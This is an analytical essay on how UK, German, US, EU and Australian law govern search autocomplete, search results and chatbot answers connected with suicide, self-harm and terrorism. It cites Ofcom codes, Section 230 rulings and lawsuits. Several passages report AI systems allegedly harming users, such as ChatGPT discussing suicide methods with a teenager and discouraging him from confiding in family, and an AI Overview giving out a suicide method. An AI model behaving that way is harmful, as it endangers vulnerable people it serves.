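Under measure F1 of Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026), general search engines with more than seven million monthly users in the UK should give people an easy way to report autocomplete suggestions that seem to lead to *priority illegal content*. This is content connected with any of the roughly 130 offences that the Online Safety Act treats as most serious, including terrorism offences and encouraging suicide.

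The company should then consider whether the suggestion's wording presents a "clear and material risk" of people encountering illegal content. If it does, the company should make sure nobody in the UK gets that suggestion again.

Suppose someone types "how can I join" and reports a suggestion that names a banned armed group. A moderator would check what the completed query brings up. If it brings up pages inviting support for the group, which is a crime in the UK, the company should remove the suggestion. If it brings up news reports and an encyclopedia article, F1 may not require the company to do anything.

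F1 is therefore narrower than Google's own policy, which bars suggestions that are dangerous in themselves. A suggestion about suicide methods could seriously harm someone in a crisis even if every page it led to was lawful.

F1 also covers only suggestions offered in the search field. It seems to leave out the searches that an engine recommends on the results page, even though that is where Borge and colleagues found Bing steering some people towards harm. Under F1, the company should deal with the reported suggestion, but it doesn't have to look for other wordings of the same question.

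### Should companies have to look for bad suggestions?

F1 depends on someone making a report, which people looking for a suicide method are unlikely to do and others may not bother to do. If one viewer in 5,000 reports a dangerous suggestion, about 5,000 people will see it, on average, by the time the first report arrives. A suggestion that appears only after a rare prefix might never reach that many people, so it could stay up for years.

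The government seems to expect companies to act on harmful content before anyone complains. In a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 21st October 2025* (2025), it said services must take steps to "search for, remove, and limit people's exposure to" content that encourages serious self-harm. It would be odd if a company had to look for dangerous pages but could wait for a complaint before checking whether its own software directed people to them.

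The first of two main objections to a duty to search is that the threat of a fine would lead companies to remove too much. When Ofcom consulted on its self-harm rules, charities including Samaritans worried that unclear guidance could cause companies to remove recovery stories and advice on reducing harm. Ofcom's *Illegal Harms updates* (2026) acknowledges that removing lawful posts can make the people who wrote them feel more isolated. This objection is serious when companies delete posts but weak when they withhold autocomplete suggestions, because a suggestion isn't anyone's personal story and people can still type the query themselves.

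The second objection is that nobody can list every dangerous query, so a company could be fined for missing one it couldn't have foreseen. Parliament could avoid this by requiring companies to test their suggestions without requiring them to catch everything. For example, a company might have to try a set of high-risk prefixes every month, in Welsh and Urdu as well as English, then fix any failures and report them to Ofcom. The largest search engines already employ people to do similar tests. The code also asks them to track new kinds of illegal content, using evidence from complaints, moderators, the police and expert groups, so regular testing would be a modest addition.

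Ofcom may move in this direction. It plans to consult in spring 2027 on extending proactive technology to more kinds of harm, according to *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026). But its new code on such technology covers services where users post content, and autocomplete would need a separate decision.

### Crisis panels and illegal pages

Under Measure F3, the same large search engines should detect general queries about suicide and queries seeking "specific, practical or instructive information" about methods, and show crisis information in response to both. The information should be prominent and suitable for children as well as adults. It should include a helpline that anyone in the UK can call at any hour, and links to free support from a reputable organisation.

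F3 doesn't clearly cover a person who writes that they can't go on but mentions neither suicide nor a method. F3 also sets no target for how many relevant queries a company must detect, so a company could miss some and still argue that it had followed the code.

A separate measure covers listed pages and applies to search engines of every size. When a company has reason to suspect that a page is illegal, it should review the page and, if it is illegal, either stop listing it or rank it lower. But the code doesn't require an illegal page to rank below other results if only illegal content is relevant to the query. This exception matters for the coded terms studied in "One Click Away", which match few other pages, because a company that chose only to demote an illegal page could leave it at the top.

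Ofcom can also act against the site itself. In 2026 it issued a final decision against an online suicide forum. If a site keeps breaking the rules, Ofcom can ask a court to order other companies to stop supporting it, and the Act names search engines as companies the order can cover. Such an order would more clearly settle what Google should list than a general appeal to its social responsibility would.

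### The self-harm amendment

F3 originally covered only suicide. In December 2025 the government made encouraging or assisting serious self-harm a priority offence, and in June 2026 Ofcom published a draft code that treats suicide and self-harm as a single kind of harm. Under the draft, someone who searches for ways to injure themselves should see a crisis panel, and F1 applies to suggestions that lead to illegal self-harm content.

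This change was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. Ofcom's *Important dates for online safety compliance* had given autumn 2026 as the expected date, subject to Parliament. The search code changed on 30 September, but the new measures concerned intimate images, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a record of developments by the law firm Reed Smith.

On 16 November the government laid more amendments before Parliament, including some to the search code. Murray did not mention self-harm in the statement about them. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them. Even if these amendments include the self-harm changes, those changes can't apply before January 2027.

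Search engines have duties about self-harm in the meantime, because these come from the Act and began when the offence gained priority status. Companies must already assess the risk and take proportionate steps to reduce it, but there is not yet a version of F3 for self-harm that lists a crisis panel as one of those steps.

### Stricter rules for children

A separate code for protecting children took effect on 25 July 2025. It covers content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, even if the content is legal. Instructions can therefore fall under the code whatever their author intended.

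Ofcom recommends that search engines rank such pages lower and use safe-search settings to exclude them from children's results. Children who search for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders should also see crisis information. These measures work only if the search engine identifies the user as a child, which it may fail to do if a 12-year-old borrows a parent's laptop.

An amendment by Baroness Finlay, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2023), would have required search engines to manage harmful suicide and self-harm content for adults as well as children. The Act as passed protects adults only from illegal content. This compromise is defensible because the case for paternalism is much stronger for children, but it does nothing for a suicidal adult who finds legal instructions.

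It is unclear whether the children's rules have worked. Reed Smith reports that Ofcom's first statutory review, in October 2026, found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content in the nine months after the duties began. The review covers online services generally, so search results might have improved while social media did not.

### The crimes behind these duties

The Suicide Act 1961 makes it a crime in England and Wales to do something that is capable of encouraging or assisting another person's suicide and is intended to do so. The maximum sentence is 14 years. The offender need not know the other person, and nobody has to attempt suicide. Section 184 of the Online Safety Act created a similar offence for self-harm serious enough to count as grievous bodily harm, with a maximum sentence of five years.

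Both offences require intention, so a search company must consider intention when it judges whether a page is illegal. To treat a page as illegal, the company must have reasonable grounds to infer that all the elements of the offence are present, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. Ofcom's guidance gives examples of posts that mention methods without the necessary intention, such as an account of someone's own experience that does not urge others to copy it. The pharmacology textbook discussed earlier is lawful for the same reason. So are many other pages that a person in danger could misuse, and the illegal content rules do not cover them, however harmful they may be.

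Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 it has also covered viewing such information online. The prosecution doesn't have to show that the reader planned an attack. In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords limited the offence to information that by its nature calls for an explanation, so a railway timetable would not count, even though an attacker could use one.

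A person with a reasonable excuse has a defence. The law gives three examples: not knowing, and having no reason to believe, that the document contained such information; working as a journalist; and doing academic research. Other excuses are possible, so a novelist or a worried parent might also have a defence, but they could be less sure of it beforehand. Once a defendant presents enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

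Asking Google how to join ISIS is not an offence under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, because a question is not a record of information useful to terrorists, but opening a document that contains such information could be. Reading about suicide methods is never a crime in the UK, since the law is meant to protect the reader. In terrorism cases the reader may be the danger, so the law can punish the search itself if it goes far enough. A careless suggestion from a search engine or chatbot could therefore expose a curious person to prosecution as well as propaganda.

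### Whether UK law covers a chatbot's answer

The Online Safety Act regulates search services and services where users can encounter one another's content. Ofcom told companies in 2024 that a generative AI tool counts as a search service if it can search more than one website or database. A chatbot that answers only from its own training and doesn't let users share anything with one another may fall outside the Act, even if people ask it the same questions they ask a search engine.

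Samaritans raised this concern with Ofcom in 2026, after Parliament had given the government a way to address it. According to SCL's *Ofcom sets out online safety priorities and roadmap*, the Crime and Policing Act, which became law at the end of April, lets ministers bring more generative AI services within the Online Safety Act. In June, Ofcom decided not to add generative AI to the risk profiles that companies must consult, because a proper review would have had to cover many kinds of harm and would have delayed the self-harm changes.

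Even if the Act covered every chatbot, its rules on illegal suicide content would still be based on crimes of intent, which suit a person who urges others to die much better than they suit a defective product. A language model cannot intend to encourage suicide in the sense the criminal law requires. Under the Act, companies must consider the state of mind of whoever can be assumed to control an automated tool, but an AI company doesn't want its users to die either. So if a chatbot explains a method to an adult because its safeguards failed, the answer might not be illegal content.

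### Germany's ruling on autocomplete

Germany's Federal Court of Justice has given the clearest answer so far on whose words a search suggestion contains, though in a case about a different harm, damage to a person's reputation. The founder of a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics found that Google completed his name with the German word for fraud and with "Scientology". He and the company sued and lost in the lower courts, but in May 2013 the Federal Court ruled largely in their favour.

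Google argued that its suggestions only showed what other users had typed. The court thought that someone who saw the founder's name beside "fraud" would expect a real connection, and that the founder did not have to tolerate the suggestion if there was none. It also held that the suggestions were Google's own content because Google's software had produced them, so the rule that shields companies from responsibility for other people's content did not apply.

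However, the court limited Google's liability for false suggestions. It reasoned that the software served a legitimate purpose and that Google could be at fault only for failing to take sufficient precautions. Google did not generally have to check its suggestions in advance, but once an affected person told it about an unlawful one, it had to prevent that suggestion from appearing again.

The UK rule is similar to the German one, except that anyone in the UK can report a suggestion, whereas the German duty began with a complaint that someone's rights had been violated. Neither rule helps much if the victim is the person typing, who may be in no state to complain.

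The court's reasoning contains an argument for requiring search engines to filter suicide methods before anyone complains. The court said that a preventive filter could be necessary and feasible in particular areas, such as child sexual abuse material. It objected to a filter for every possible insult or false accusation, because Google would have to know the truth about everyone. A filter for suicide methods doesn't require that knowledge, and Google and Microsoft have filtered such suggestions for years, so the court's main reason for waiting for a complaint hardly applies here.

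### Section 230 in the United States

American law gives search engines strong protection. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a company providing an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If Google lists a website that describes a suicide method, a bereaved family generally can't sue Google as though it had written the page.

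The protection covers only information from another source. A company loses it for information that it is responsible for creating or developing, even in part. The further a product moves from listing to writing, the harder it is to say that someone else provided the information:

| What the user sees | Argument that Section 230 applies | Argument that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Listed page | Somebody else wrote it | Very weak for an ordinary listing |
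| Suggestion from the log | Other users typed the words | The company chose to offer them |
| Suggestion from a model | The model learned from other people's searches | Perhaps nobody typed the words |
| Generated answer | It draws on other people's pages | The company's model wrote the sentences |

In *Obado v. Magedson* (2014), a federal court in New Jersey held that Section 230 protected suggested search terms because they showed only that other people had connected the words. The German court reasoned the opposite way. The New Jersey ruling came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other judges. Its reasoning would also be much less convincing for suggestions that a language model composes, since the suggestions in the case were drawn from what people had already written or typed.

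In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student killed in the 2015 ISIS attacks in Paris, alleged that YouTube had helped ISIS by recommending its videos. Google, which owns YouTube, relied on Section 230 in its defense. The Supreme Court declined to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations, because it thought the family had little or no claim even if Section 230 did not protect Google.

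The Court explained why in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a similar case decided the same day. To be liable for aiding a terrorist attack, a company must consciously and culpably take part in it. Providing a service to billions of people, with software that treated ISIS videos like any other videos, was not enough. A search engine that suggested "isis" because many people had typed it would have a strong defence on the same grounds, at least until someone warned the company.

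During oral argument in *Gonzalez*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect an AI system that writes something new, since this goes beyond selecting or summarising other people's content, but his remark was not a ruling. Courts might also protect an AI Overview that quotes one sentence from a website but not a chatbot's advice to someone in distress, because the quotation is much closer to an ordinary search result.

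Lower courts have since disagreed about recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court let a mother sue over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, who had copied a dangerous challenge after TikTok recommended a video of it. The judges treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another appeals court held that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithms had helped radicalise a man who murdered nine people at a church.

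In *Anderson*, the court said that if the girl had found the video by searching for it, TikTok might have looked more like a store of other people's content than a promoter of it. On that view, an unrequested suggestion is harder to protect from liability than a search result, which fits the moral difference between volunteering information and supplying it on request.

Even if a company lost the protection of Section 230, the family could hold it liable only by showing that it had broken some other law, and the First Amendment limits what those laws can punish. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court reviewed the conviction of a man who had urged strangers online to kill themselves. The court struck down the state's ban on encouraging suicide because the ban restricted too much speech, but upheld the ban on assisting it. In England, he could have been convicted for encouragement alone.

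### Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

Most American suits against chatbot makers argue that the chatbot was a defective product or that the company was negligent. This framing helps plaintiffs with both obstacles. They can say they object to the company's design, such as a failure to end a dangerous conversation or a personality that encourages dependence, and not to something another person published.

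The first well-known case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in Florida in 2024. A mother alleged that her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed, and was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the death.

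In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their son over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It says that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If ChatGPT both discussed methods with him and directed him to help, the case will show why the two should be judged separately.

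More families have sued since. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports that a Canadian mother sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in an American court in June. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in San Francisco. They accuse OpenAI of negligence over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to other people's mental health. These are allegations, and the number of suits doesn't prove any of them.

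Causation may be the hardest thing to prove. A chat log can show exactly what a person read before dying, which is much better evidence than families usually have about a web search, but not what the person would have done without the chatbot. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a free act that breaks the causal link between a defendant's conduct and the death, though there are exceptions, such as when the defendant had a special duty of care. Plaintiffs will argue that a company takes on a similar duty when its product detects a crisis and continues the conversation.

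Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself against a claim for damages in California by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that its product didn't cause the harm or that the harm wasn't foreseeable.

The North Carolina family who sued Google in November 2026 reportedly did so over AI tools inside a search engine. Their suit may therefore raise the Section 230 question more directly than the suits against OpenAI. Google could argue that an answer summarising other people's pages is another form of search result, an argument that fits a standalone chatbot less well.

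### American laws on companion chatbots

Several states have passed laws without waiting for these cases to be decided. New York's law on *AI companions*, systems designed to simulate a continuing personal relationship, took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. Operators must also remind users that they are not talking to a human.

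California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts. Operators must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without identifying users. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

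Those annual reports could supply some of the information researchers lack, though a count of referrals won't show how many were correct or whether anyone called. The California protocol could also do harm if a company took the easiest route and had its chatbot change the subject whenever someone mentioned suicide. The law should be read as forbidding this when a person expresses suicidal thoughts, since it requires a referral, but a chatbot might comply by giving the referral and then saying nothing more.

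Whether either law applies depends on what counts as a companion. California's definition covers a system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over many interactions. Character.AI plainly qualifies, and many people use ChatGPT in that way. A search engine's AI summary probably doesn't, because it answers one query and doesn't try to sustain a relationship. A chat app could therefore have a legal duty that a search engine showing the same words does not.

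### The European Union and Australia

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated Google Search and Bing as search engines of this size in April 2023. Each year, these companies must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to children and to people's physical and mental well-being, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. They must consider their algorithms in the assessment, which would include autocomplete. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

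The Digital Services Act doesn't require companies to show a crisis panel or remove particular suggestions. This flexibility lets regulators consider suggestions that are harmful but legal, which F1 does not cover. It also makes a breach harder to identify, because Google can defend any reasonable set of measures. The Act bars governments from requiring companies to monitor everything, but regularly testing their own suggestions for suicide methods would be much more limited.

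A chatbot can fall under these rules if it works as a search engine. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. But the strictest duties begin only after the Commission designates a service. The EU's separate AI Act bans systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as a person's age, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a chatbot designed to make lonely users dependent on it, but it is harder to apply to one that gives a dangerous answer by mistake.

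Australia's rules are more specific. A code that took effect in December 2025 requires search engines to show crisis information for searches about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. It also calls for safe-search filters on accounts that likely belong to children, and for steps against autocomplete predictions that are sexually explicit or violent. Since March 2026, another code has required companies that offer AI companions to keep children from conversations that encourage suicide or self-harm, using age checks where the risk is high.

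Australian criminal law also deals with suicide instructions more directly than English law does. Since 2006 it has been an offence to use the internet to publish material that promotes a particular suicide method or gives instructions for it, if the person intends the material to promote or teach that method. People can still debate euthanasia publicly and campaign to change the law, as long as they don't have that intention. This is a sensible line because it separates discussion of whether people should be able to end their lives from advice on how to do it.

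### What each set of rules reaches

The laws differ mainly in which part of the system they regulate:

| Rules | Suggestion | Listed page | Generated answer | Response to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK search code | Remove if reported and likely to lead to illegal content | Remove or demote if illegal | Covered if the service counts as search | Crisis panel |
| German ruling | Stop once notified that it violates someone's rights | Not at issue | Not at issue | None |
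| Section 230 | Protection unsettled | Company usually protected | Protection unsettled | None |
| EU Digital Services Act | Part of the risk assessment | Part of the risk assessment | Covered within a designated service | Company chooses |
| Australian codes | Limits on explicit and violent predictions | Filters for children | Limits on companions for children | Crisis information |
| California and New York | None | None | California requires a protocol for companions | Referral to a crisis service |

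The duty to offer help is the most common and the easiest for legislators to impose. A company can show a helpline without deciding whether a page is illegal or its author meant harm. In the United States, the duty also avoids much of the dispute about Section 230, because a law requiring a referral regulates the company's own conduct when someone is in danger.

Most of these rules would be hard to apply to the AI Overview that gave a suicide method to people searching for a celebrity's relative. In the UK, the description was probably not illegal, because Google did not intend to encourage suicide, and a search for somebody's name would not trigger F3. California's law would apply only if AI Overviews counted as a companion. A family could sue in an American court, but would have to prove that the description led to a particular death. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission could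 ask the simpler question of whether Google assessed the risk that its summaries would spread details of suicide methods and took reasonable steps to prevent this.
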